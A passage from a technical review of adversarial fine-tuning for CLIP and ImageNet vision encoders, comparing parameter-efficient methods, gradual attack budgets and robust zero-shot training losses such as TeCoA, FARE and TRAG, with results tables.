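Full fine-tuning is the best method for ordinary CLIP here. LoRA reaches about 90% of its robust accuracy with less than 1% of the trainable parameters. Parameter count doesn't explain how the other methods rank, since bias-only training beats adapters while training far fewer parameters. Despite its much larger pretraining set, CLIP is less robust than the ordinary ImageNet model with every method except bias-only training, where it leads by less than a point.

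Starting from a robust model helps the parameter-efficient methods most. Compared with starting from the ordinary ImageNet model, it adds about one point of robust accuracy to full fine-tuning, but more than 20 points to adapters, bias tuning and VPT-Deep.

The linear probe on CLIP classifies three quarters of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones, even though it was trained on attacked images. Bad starting values in the head are unlikely to be the cause. For any fixed attack, the cross-entropy loss of a linear head is convex in its weights, so the loss under the strongest attack, a maximum of convex functions, is also convex and has no poor local minima. This argument isn't conclusive because PGD only approximates the strongest attack, but the result is consistent with a frozen encoder limiting how robust any head can be.

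### The collapse on Caltech-256

On Caltech-256, the results from both ordinary models are much worse.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet (%) | CLIP (%) | Robust ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 52.82 / 25.91 | 37.16 / 5.29 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| LoRA | 1.01 / 1.07 | 4.86 / 4.86 | 75.22 / 45.16 |
| Biases only | 41.07 / 16.07 | 8.59 / 4.95 | 77.09 / 47.19 |
| Adapters | 46.24 / 10.94 | 7.95 / 6.60 | 78.11 / 46.51 |
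| VPT-Deep | 36.94 / 9.89 | 7.70 / 4.86 | 75.54 / 46.79 |
| Linear probe | 53.80 / 0.50 | 26.06 / 0.54 | 79.35 / 48.22 |

LoRA on CLIP scored 4.86% both with and without an attack, which is what a model would score if it ignored the image and always named the same class. That model would score 0.39% on a balanced test set with 257 classes, but this test set isn't balanced. Hua and colleagues trained on 57 images from every class and tested on the rest, so the score depends on the size of the class the model names. Two runs with the Swin Transformer, a vision model that computes attention within local windows, show the same pattern. Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights, LoRA scored 0.29% clean and 0.28% robust, and bias-only training scored 1.44% on both.

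Training can easily push a model towards such an answer. Giving all 257 classes equal probability gives a loss of $\ln 257\approx5.5$. If the model instead predicts confidently and the attack cuts the correct class's probability to 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. Until the encoder has some features that survive the attack, ignoring the image is a safer way to keep the loss down.

Two results suggest that the poor performance on Caltech-256 comes from failed optimisation rather than a limit of the parameter-efficient methods. LoRA reached 47.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the same ordinary ImageNet weights that gave about 1% on Caltech-256. Full fine-tuning of CLIP also did badly on Caltech-256, even though it trains all the model's weights.

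The learning rates are one possible cause. For full fine-tuning with a random head, the search covered base rates from $10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-3}$, scaled by batch size, while Wortsman and colleagues had used rates as low as $3\times10^{-6}$ to fine-tune CLIP on clean images. But a wider search, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$, didn't solve the problem in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), where a fully fine-tuned LAION-2B CLIP still reached only 23.02% clean and 7.29% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 at 8/255.

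### Raising the budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues then kept the same hyperparameters and changed only the attack budget during training. In a run of 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the first 12 use clean images. The budget then rises in a straight line until epoch 37 and stays at its target $\varepsilon_g$:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\varepsilon_g & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

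With a target of 8/255, for example, the budget at epoch 22 is 3.2/255. This schedule raised the CLIP model's clean accuracy from 23.02% to 70.68% and its robust accuracy from 7.29% to 33.70%. Hua and colleagues got 71.01% clean and 36.68% robust accuracy by fully fine-tuning the robust ImageNet model. The two studies used slightly different attacks, but in this case the schedule removed most of the apparent need for a robust encoder.

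The proposed explanation is that a fixed perturbation budget delays learning of the task. On clean images, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. At a fixed 4/255, accuracy took about 10 epochs to pass 5% on Caltech-256, 25 on Stanford Cars and more than 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100 types of aircraft. Longer delays were associated with worse final models, with a correlation above 0.9.

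A random head can't be the whole cause. In a test with a Swin model on Stanford Cars, Ngnawé and colleagues trained on clean images for 12 epochs and then switched straight to images attacked at strength 4/255. The head had already learned the task, but clean accuracy fell to 1.9% and didn't recover. With the gradual increase in attack strength, it finished at 84.7%. The encoder seems to need time to replace its fragile features while the model can still classify some of the attacked images.

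The same study also tested publicly available robust encoders. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 for ViT-B/16 models after full fine-tuning.

| Starting model and training budget | Caltech-256 (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fixed | 15.49 | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| CLIP, gradual | 46.64 | 33.90 | 58.60 |
| Robust ImageNet, fixed | 57.73 | 43.30 | 49.30 |
| Robust ImageNet, gradual | 57.93 | 34.80 | 43.40 |

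The robust encoder keeps a lead of around ten points on Caltech-256 and Aircraft, but CLIP beats it by nine points on Cars. CLIP's pretraining can therefore help more than starting from a robust encoder on some tasks, if the training works. These figures come from a ten-step version of PGD with automatic step sizes. The paper also reports AutoAttack results for a few Swin models, whose robust accuracy was only one or two points lower than under PGD, but it reports none for CLIP.

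Ngnawé and colleagues left LoRA and similar methods for future work, so it isn't known whether the schedule would prevent the other runs from collapsing. LoRA doesn't always collapse, though. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports large gains in accuracy under PGD from adversarial LoRA on CLIP, and *FullLoRA* (2024) reports gains for ordinarily trained Vision Transformers.

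### What a robust encoder passes on

A linear probe can't make an encoder robust or damage one that already is. To measure how much robustness each method preserves, Hua and colleagues adapted the robust ImageNet model on clean images only, then attacked the adapted models at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust (%) | Caltech-256, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.58 / 9.57 | 80.02 / 6.41 |
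| LoRA | 97.80 / 21.58 | 84.85 / 6.49 |
| Biases only | 97.95 / 9.35 | 86.66 / 4.09 |
| Adapters | 97.65 / 8.15 | 85.59 / 9.65 |
| VPT-Deep | 97.51 / 10.22 | 85.27 / 8.96 |
| Linear probe | 89.57 / 19.87 | 82.85 / 32.72 |

On Caltech-256, linear probing keeps 32.72% robust accuracy, while full fine-tuning keeps 6.41% and also has lower clean accuracy. With Swin the gap is wider, at 47.10% against 0.16%. Hua and colleagues attribute this to feature distortion, because every other method changes what the encoder computes, and training on clean images does not keep it robust. Training very few parameters does not preserve robustness either, since bias-only training loses the most on ViT.

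The probe's advantage largely disappears on CIFAR-10. The probe still has about twice the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning, but LoRA's is slightly higher, and the probe's clean accuracy is about eight points below that of the other methods. The frozen ImageNet features probably suit the upscaled CIFAR-10 images less well, and a frozen encoder can resist attacks without separating the new classes clearly.

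Theory would also predict this. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves bounds on a linear classifier's robustness in terms of the robustness of its input features. A robust encoder limits how far an attack can move the image vector, but the vector's distance from the nearest class boundary depends on how well the features separate the new classes.

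Hua and colleagues suggest a test for this that takes little compute. They compared the clean accuracy of an ordinary probe with that of ordinary full fine-tuning, and the robust accuracy of an adversarial probe with that of adversarial full fine-tuning. The two relative differences had a correlation of 0.896. With Swin on Caltech-256, the ordinary probe is 3% less accurate than ordinary full fine-tuning in relative terms, and the adversarial probe is 11% more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary probe is 8% less accurate and the adversarial probe is 37% less robust. The correlation may be less reliable than it looks, because they paired each probe with every fine-tuned model for the same dataset, so the 51 models produced many points that aren't independent.

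### Inherited and newly trained robustness

All six methods have higher robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues treat the robust accuracy that remains after clean fine-tuning as inherited from the robust encoder, and the additional accuracy from adversarial fine-tuning as newly trained. For Swin on Caltech-256, the linear probe reaches 54.47% robust accuracy, of which 47.10 points are inherited and 7.37 are newly trained. Full fine-tuning reaches 49.13%, of which 0.16 points are inherited and 48.97 are newly trained.

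This split understates what full fine-tuning gets from the robust encoder. Hua and colleagues reached only 34.77% when they adversarially fine-tuned the ordinary ImageNet Swin, so the robust start added about 14 points, even though the split puts the inherited part close to zero. Clean fine-tuning erases robustness that adversarial fine-tuning would have preserved, so subtracting the clean fine-tuning result counts that preserved robustness as new.

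Inherited robustness also depends on the budget used in pretraining, which was 4/255 here. On Stanford Dogs, the adversarial probe on Swin had 73.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the highest of the six methods with a random head. At 8/255 it fell to 30.9%, below every method except full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues conjecture that the encoder isn't robust beyond the budget used in pretraining.

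This was not visible under PGD, the weaker test. At 8/255, the probe scored 45.45% under PGD, the best result of the six, and adapters scored 42.24%. Under AutoAttack, the probe's score was more than 14 points lower, while the adapters' score was only about six points lower. The claim that a probe is the most robust method on Caltech-256 is also based on PGD. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, adapters, VPT-Deep and bias-only training all beat the Swin probe, by at most one point.

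### Training the head first

Earlier methods for keeping an encoder's robustness used full fine-tuning. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation to rescale activations by their mean and standard deviation. It trains two copies of the network, with shared weights, on attacked images. One copy keeps the statistics from robust pretraining, while the other calculates them from the new data. Over five datasets, this beat plain adversarial training by 2.18 points of clean accuracy and 1.21 points of robust accuracy. The method doesn't carry over directly to CLIP's Vision Transformers, which normalise each token separately and store no such statistics.

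*AutoLoRa* (2023) trains on clean images through a LoRA branch and on attacked images through the main network, so that gradients from the clean images don't pull the main weights away from robust features. Despite its name, the method still fine-tunes the whole network.

Hua and colleagues propose a simpler method, robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which applies the idea behind LP-FT to attacked images:

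1. Freeze the robust encoder and train a linear head on attacked images.
2. Start from that head and continue adversarial training with full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA or biases.

In the second stage, new modules start with no effect on the output, so the model begins as the robust probe. Hua and colleagues left out VPT because even a prompt token of zeros takes a share of the attention and changes the output. They describe starting both LoRA matrices at zero, which is probably a mistake, because neither matrix would then receive a gradient and LoRA could never learn. LoRA did learn in the CIFAR-10 results, so anyone repeating the method should start only one matrix at zero.

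RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD by an average of 2.44 points across the four methods and five datasets. These gains are calculated from the paper's results table, whose caption swaps the two numbers. Under AutoAttack, the average gain was 3.53 points. The table shows robust accuracy for Swin under AutoAttack, first with a random head and then with RoLI. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

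| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Caltech-256 (%) | CUB-200 (%) | Stanford Dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.9 → 56.3 | 31.8 → 32.7 | 62.6 → 70.4 | 49.7 → 52.1 | 42.5 → 73.5 |
| Adapters | 50.8 → 51.1 | 29.2 → 29.1 | 66.7 → 65.8 | 40.3 → 40.6 | 68.5 → 75.2 |
| LoRA | 53.0 → 53.9 | 29.0 → 30.0 | 62.8 → 65.7 | 44.7 → 44.6 | 63.3 → 74.3 |
| Biases only | 52.3 → 53.9 | 31.0 → 29.8 | 65.8 → 65.7 | 46.2 → 43.5 | 67.3 → 74.8 |
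| Linear probe | 26.6 | 18.4 | 65.7 | 40.4 | 73.5 |

Most of the average gain comes from Stanford Dogs. Without that dataset, the gain shrinks to 0.9 points, the average of 3.1 points for full fine-tuning and about 0.2 for each of the other three methods. Stanford Dogs is also unusually favourable to the robust encoder because its photographs come from ImageNet, so the encoder had already learned to recognise dog breeds in attacked images and may have seen some of the test images.

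On this dataset, full fine-tuning in the second stage adds nothing to the linear probe. The RoLI model matches the probe in both AutoAttack accuracy (73.5%) and clean accuracy (91.55%). The 31-point gain therefore reflects the damage that full fine-tuning from a random head does to good features. The same is true of LoRA and bias tuning on Caltech-256, where RoLI again matches the probe's 65.7%. The second stage helps much more on CIFAR-10, where full fine-tuning raises the probe's 26.6% to 56.3%.

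RoLI is still the best recipe in the study for full fine-tuning, with gains on all five datasets and an average of 57.0% under AutoAttack. No other combination exceeds 53.7%. Under PGD at 8/255, RoLI averaged 46.25%, compared with 39.32% for AutoLoRa and 36.41% for TWINS. Part of that lead comes from a stronger network, since AutoLoRa and TWINS used a ResNet-50, while adversarial full fine-tuning of Swin from a random head reached 40.04%.

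RoLI takes longer because both stages need attacks. Training the head on clean images instead takes less time. With full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, robust accuracy under PGD was 49.13% from a random head, 52.85% from a clean head and 55.42% from a robust head. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 59.12%, 59.34% and 60.85%, so the clean head was almost no better than the random one.

### Do these results hold for a robust CLIP encoder?

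No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the six-method comparison on a robust CLIP encoder, although TeCoA and FARE both produce such encoders and *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two. A linear probe would plausibly preserve these encoders' robustness too, since the argument about frozen encoders doesn't depend on how the encoder was pretrained. The rest of the ranking could change. CLIP also has text vectors that can replace the random head, but Hua and colleagues didn't test this option.

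The largest later comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), covers ordinary CLIP but no robust version of it. It adapted 40 pretrained models to six small datasets with attacks at 4/255, using linear probing for 50 epochs and full fine-tuning for 5 or 50. Its overall score is the sum, over the six datasets, of accuracy on clean images, three types of attack and common corruptions such as blur, with a maximum of 30. The best model scored 19.79 with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 9.13 with a linear probe and 7.73 with 5 epochs of full fine-tuning.

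Robustly pretrained models took the top three places both for linear probes and for short fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked only ninth. Robust pretraining therefore matters most when the encoder changes little, either because it's frozen or because training is short.

The training loss matters as well. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, which trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions:

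$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, KL measures how far apart two such vectors are, and $\beta$ was 1. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES raised the score of an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 from 8.55 to 12.83. A robust ImageNet ViT-B scored 7.74 with plain adversarial training and 9.28 with TRADES. The clean term may help CLIP as a gradual budget does, by letting the model learn the task before it can withstand the attack. The score also rewards accuracy on clean and corrupted images, so CLIP's higher score doesn't prove that it resisted the attacks better.

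## Can the image encoder be made robust once and reused for new tasks?

A user can adversarially train CLIP's image encoder once, usually on ImageNet, and keep a useful degree of robustness when applying it to other datasets by typing in their class names. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compared seven such encoders on 16 datasets. At an attack budget of 2/255, they classified between 26% and 35% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0.35% for the original CLIP. They also lost between 6 and 16 percentage points of clean accuracy on average, and much more on some datasets.

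### TeCoA: training against text vectors

*Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). TeCoA adversarially trains the image encoder on ImageNet with the cross-entropy loss, using the text vectors of the class names as a fixed head.

To see what this does, let $z$ be the vector of an attacked image, $t_k$ the text vector of class $k$ (both scaled to length 1), and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The loss pushes $z$ in this direction:

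$$-\nabla_z L = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(t_y - \sum_k p_k\,t_k\Big)$$

If an attacked picture of a dog gets 10% for "dog" and 90% for "cat", the push on the image vector is $0.9\,(t_{\text{dog}}-t_{\text{cat}})/\tau$. This moves the vector towards the text for "dog" and away from the text for "cat", where the attacker had steered it.

Because the text encoder doesn't change, the sentences for classes outside ImageNet keep their old vectors, and the retrained image encoder still maps images into the same space. If the encoder were trained with a new, randomly initialised head instead, nothing in the training would keep pictures of dogs near the word "dog". *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, says that standard adversarial training destroys zero-shot classification because it breaks this alignment between images and text.

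Mao and colleagues report that their method, TeCoA, improved robust accuracy over the original CLIP by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the model hadn't trained on. They trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten passes through the data, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). The gain looks reproducible, since TeCoA reached 38.4% robust accuracy on Cui and colleagues' 16 datasets when they trained it on ImageNet at 1/255, and undefended CLIP has almost none at this budget.

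*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which proposes a rival method, objected that TeCoA had only been shown to work under extremely small perturbations. This was a fair criticism. TeCoA still helps against perturbations of 4/255 if it is trained on perturbations of that size, but in Cui and colleagues' tests its robust accuracy was then only 14.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 65.6% to 37.5%.

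### Three losses side by side

Two later methods are designed to preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights further from their original values than fine-tuning on clean images did. They took this as a sign of overfitting to the training dataset, and their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), from Schlarmann and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP without class labels.

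Let $f_0$ be the original image encoder, $f_\phi$ the one in training, $x$ a clean image and $x'$ its attacked version. Let $p_0$ and $p_\phi$ be the probabilities that the two encoders give to the training classes through the text vectors. The losses are:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{TeCoA}} &= -\log p_\phi(y\mid x')\\[4pt]
L_{\text{PMG-AFT}} &= -\log p_\phi(y\mid x') + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(x')\,\|\,p_\phi(x)\big)\\[4pt]
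L_{\text{FARE}} &= \big\|f_\phi(x')-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2
\end{aligned}$$

In TeCoA and PMG-AFT, the attack on the training images maximises the cross-entropy term. In FARE, it maximises the distance itself.

PMG-AFT's first extra term keeps the new encoder's predictions close to the original's, and the second keeps its predictions on attacked images close to those on clean ones, much as TRADES does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. In their tests on 16 datasets at 1/255, the first term raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the second raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. So the first term mainly helps clean accuracy, and most of the extra robustness comes from the second.

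PMG-AFT gives the attacked image to the original model as well as the model being trained. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so an attack that fools one also fools the other, which makes the original model's predictions poor training targets. FARE gives the original model the clean image instead.

FARE's loss asks for two things at once. An attack should not move the image vector, and the vector should stay where the original CLIP put it. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves the match with any text $t$:

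$$\big|\cos(f_\phi(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|f_\phi(x)\|}\right)\big\|f_\phi(x)-f_0(x)\big\|$$

The argument depends only on the two image vectors, so the bound also holds if the new encoder receives the attacked image. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.05 away, each cosine similarity can change by at most 0.01. A lead of 0.03 for "dog" over "cat" then shrinks to 0.01 at worst, so the label stays the same.

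Real encoders don't get nearly that close. Cui and colleagues measured the squared distance between the new and original vectors, scaled to length 1, on 15 datasets. For FARE the average was 0.161 on clean images and 0.194 on attacked ones, which corresponds to cosine similarities of about 0.92 and 0.90. The theorem guarantees nothing about labels at such distances, so the evidence for FARE is experimental. TeCoA's vectors move much further, to a cosine similarity of about 0.78 on clean images and 0.76 on attacked ones. Retraining, rather than the attack, causes nearly all of that shift.

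Schlarmann and colleagues identify two causes of this drift. TeCoA trains only against the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so it does nothing to preserve an image's similarity to other texts. Its loss also depends only on cosine similarity, so training can change the length of each image vector without affecting the loss. This doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but it can matter for larger models that use the raw vector.

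### Visual prompts and full fine-tuning

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the encoder had to be retrained, by comparing full fine-tuning with visual prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights frozen. Visual prompt tuning was more effective without text guidance in the loss, but full fine-tuning was more effective with it. A plausible explanation is that full fine-tuning can change the image features more, which helps the model learn robust features if the loss protects their alignment with text but ruins that alignment if it doesn't.

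Wang, Zhang and colleagues report results for the case with text guidance. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with either full fine-tuning or visual prompts made up of a learned pattern the size of the image plus 100 learned tokens. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Method | TinyImageNet, clean / robust (%) | 15 other datasets, clean / robust (%) |
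|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.0 / 0.4 | 60.2 / 18.5 |
| TeCoA, full fine-tuning | 48.8 / 19.3 | 46.9 / 27.5 |
| TeCoA, visual prompts | 44.9 / 18.6 | 27.4 / 18.2 |
| PMG-AFT, full fine-tuning | 46.9 / 14.8 | 56.3 / 33.1 |
| PMG-AFT, visual prompts | 52.1 / 20.7 | 35.0 / 22.9 |

With TeCoA's loss, visual prompts do almost as well as full fine-tuning on the training dataset, and with PMG-AFT's loss they do clearly better. They do worse than full fine-tuning on the other datasets, where prompts trained with TeCoA's loss more than halve clean accuracy even though CLIP's weights are unchanged. These results therefore favour full fine-tuning for an encoder that has to work on many tasks, but not for a robust classifier that only has to work on one.

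The robust accuracy figures are too high because they come from the same weak PGD attack that overstated the original CLIP's robustness. Under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, full fine-tuning averaged 10.3% robust accuracy over all 16 datasets with TeCoA's loss and 17.9% with PMG-AFT's. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA was larger under this stronger attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results for visual prompts.

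### The cost in clean accuracy

Cui and colleagues' comparison of the three losses is more useful because they train on ImageNet and use a stronger test, two attacks from AutoAttack with 20 steps each. The table gives average clean and robust accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets, with the same budget in training and testing. The original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 65.6%.

| Budget | TeCoA, clean / robust (%) | PMG-AFT, clean / robust (%) | FARE, clean / robust (%) |
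|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 38.7 |
| 2/255 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 54.1 / 32.0 | 57.1 / 29.3 |
| 3/255 | 42.9 / 18.9 | 46.3 / 22.6 | 52.5 / 22.8 |
| 4/255 | 37.5 / 14.0 | 42.0 / 17.6 | 47.7 / 17.9 |

FARE keeps the most clean accuracy at every budget. PMG-AFT is more robust than FARE at the two smaller budgets, but at 3/255 and 4/255 the two are almost equally robust and FARE's clean accuracy is about six points higher. TeCoA is the worst of the three on both measures at every budget, though the gap may be smaller than it seems, because Cui and colleagues ran it for ten passes through the data, as in the original recipe. Schlarmann and colleagues had found that TeCoA works better with two passes, ten PGD steps and a different optimizer, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopted those settings.

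PMG-AFT's settings are also a compromise. The method was developed on TinyImageNet, and its default settings may not suit ImageNet, according to *AGFT* (2026), an earlier paper by Cui, Guan, Zhang and one other author. For its own comparison, *AGFT* tuned only the learning rate.

Averages hide how uneven the cost is. At 2/255, the results on five of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean (%) | TeCoA, clean / robust (%) | PMG-AFT, clean / robust (%) | FARE, clean / robust (%) |
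|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used in training) | 61.9 | 55.7 / 23.3 | 61.2 / 32.1 | 56.9 / 23.8 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 97.3 | 90.2 / 69.2 | 93.3 / 76.8 | 93.8 / 74.4 |
| Food-101 | 83.5 | 41.8 / 11.4 | 52.5 / 17.7 | 64.7 / 17.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.6 | 25.3 / 6.1 | 32.8 / 9.3 | 48.7 / 9.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.7 | 19.6 / 10.9 | 22.9 / 11.9 | 17.6 / 7.7 |

A robust encoder works reasonably well for everyday objects. On STL-10, FARE loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy and still labels three quarters of the attacked images correctly. On Food-101, however, TeCoA labels only half as many clean images correctly as the original CLIP encoder. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes, all three encoders are close to random guessing under attack, and FARE is no better than the others even on clean images. FARE's loss keeps the vectors close to the original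 encoder's only for the images it trains on, which come from ImageNet, and ImageNet isn't a satellite image dataset.

Among encoders trained to be robust, larger ones are more accurate. With ViT-L/14 at 2/255, FARE reaches 69.1% clean and 45.0% robust accuracy, about 12 and 16 points more than with ViT-B/32. It also overtakes PMG-AFT, which reaches 43.4% robust accuracy, so which of the two is more robust depends on the encoder as well as on the perturbation budget.

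### What later methods add

Research since FARE has mostly looked for better ways to keep the new encoder close to the original. TGA-ZSR is meant to preserve which parts of an image the original CLIP attends to for a given text. QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, combines FARE's approach with detailed image captions instead of class names. *AGFT* replaces the correct label with the original model's probabilities, smoothed by a temperature, so training on a picture of a husky also preserves some of its similarity to "wolf". Cui and colleagues cite two methods from 2025 that work on the geometry of the shared space, one of which aligns the image and text subspaces.

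Their own method, TRAG (Textual Response-Aware Guidance), starts from a comparison of the two ways of staying close to the original. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the new vector of the attacked image and the original vector of the clean image, both scaled to length 1. A scaled version of FARE's loss penalises $\|\Delta\|^2$, which treats every direction alike. Matching the original's probabilities on the clean image penalises, to a close approximation for small $\Delta$:

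$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\big((t_i-t_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the original model's probability for class $i$. Suppose the model gives a picture 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf", and 0.1% each for "lorry" and "van". The direction separating dogs from wolves gets a weight of 0.081, while the one separating lorries from vans gets 0.000001. Matching probabilities therefore helps preserve the distinctions that matter for this picture but puts almost no weight on nearly all the others, including those that a future task may need.

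TRAG aims for something in between. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it calculates how the text vector changes when the word vectors fed into the text encoder change slightly. The directions in which the text vector changes most presumably correspond to changes in meaning, so TRAG penalises drift along them most heavily. It weights the class names by their similarity to the clean image and adds the penalty to TeCoA's loss.

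The table compares all seven methods at 2/255 with ViT-B/32. It separates ImageNet from the other 15 datasets, whose averages are calculated from the paper's figures. The training times are for two consumer graphics cards.

| Method | ImageNet, clean / robust (%) | 15 other datasets, clean / robust (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 55.7 / 23.3 | 48.8 / 26.5 | 4.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2 / 32.1 | 53.6 / 32.0 | 6.2 |
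| FARE | 56.9 / 23.8 | 57.1 / 29.7 | 3.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 70.5 / 38.7 | 51.4 / 28.7 | 7.4 |
| QT-AFT | 55.1 / 24.4 | 56.1 / 30.2 | 3.3 |
| AGFT | 59.9 / 32.8 | 56.1 / 33.7 | 4.6 |
| TRAG | 71.2 / 41.5 | 58.8 / 34.7 | 4.1 |

TRAG leads in every accuracy column. ImageNet needs its own column because a method's ranking there can differ from its ranking on datasets it wasn't trained on. TGA-ZSR, for example, is second only to TRAG on ImageNet, with higher clean accuracy than the original CLIP, but is one of the weaker methods on the untrained datasets. Making an encoder robust takes hours on modest hardware.

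However, much of TRAG's lead seems to come from the training procedure rather than from the text encoder's responses. When Cui and colleagues used the simple penalty $\|\Delta\|^2$ in the same procedure, also on top of TeCoA's loss, it scored 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy over all 16 datasets, beating every earlier method in the comparison on both measures. TRAG's full penalty scored 59.6% and 35.1%. Assigning the response directions to the wrong class names lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and robust accuracy by only 0.3. I expect a second training run would change the results by a similar amount, though the paper's main tables don't include the spread between runs.

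Matching probabilities in the same procedure gave 54.8% clean and 34.9% robust accuracy. Matching the vectors instead gives about four points more clean accuracy and nearly the same robustness, which agrees with the argument about neglected directions.

### Reuse inside larger models

LLaVA, the assistant that uses CLIP's image encoder, is a demanding test of reuse. Its language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder were trained on the original CLIP's vectors, and in these experiments the researchers replace the encoder without retraining either one.

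Schlarmann and colleagues did this with encoders trained at 4/255. On COCO captioning, the original encoder scored 115.5 on clean images and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. FARE scored 102.4 and 40.9, and TeCoA scored 88.3 and 35.3. Both encoders stopped the attack that had made LLaVA reply with a web link. But when given the unaltered street photograph, LLaVA described people standing in a parking lot with the TeCoA encoder, and a busy street with FARE.

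Training at 2/255 instead of 4/255 preserves more clean performance but gives less robustness. Averaged over two captioning and two question-answering tasks, LLaVA with the 2/255 FARE encoder scored 71.1 on clean images and 20.1 under attack at 4/255, compared with 65.0 and 26.3 for the encoder trained at 4/255. With the original encoder, LLaVA scored 76.2 and 1.0. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted the targeted attacks, so training at 2/255 isn't suitable for someone worried about attackers choosing the model's replies.

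Cui and colleagues' results show that an encoder that works well as a robust classifier doesn't necessarily work well as a component of a larger model. The table compares ViT-L/14 encoders, trained and attacked at 2/255, as zero-shot classifiers on the 16 datasets and inside LLaVA on COCO.

| Encoder | Classification, clean / robust (%) | LLaVA captions, clean / attacked (score) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.1 / 40.0 | 101.9 / 40.4 |
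| PMG-AFT | 63.9 / 43.4 | 93.1 / 35.8 |
| FARE | 69.1 / 45.0 | 115.7 / 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 69.1 / 45.4 | 117.9 / 71.3 |
| AGFT | 67.4 / 46.8 | 102.9 / 38.4 |
| TRAG | 70.8 / 49.5 | 116.2 / 73.5 |

AGFT is slightly more robust than FARE as a classifier but scores little more than half as much under attack inside LLaVA. The three encoders that do well in LLaVA all come from methods that penalise movement of the image vector itself. The other three use only class probabilities, which leave the vector's length and many of its directions free. (These attacked scores aren't comparable with Schlarmann and colleagues', whose attack left their own 2/255 FARE encoder with only 53.6 at the same budget.)

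Robust encoders are useful for retrieval too. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on attacked web images and their captions, then tested whether it ranked a correct caption first for photographs from Flickr30k. The original CLIP did so for 82.6% of clean images and 0.3% of images attacked at 2/255. TeCoA scored 69.2% on clean images and 45.0% on attacked ones, FARE 78.7% and 52.5%, and TRAG 81.1% and 58.7%.

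### A new head on a robust encoder

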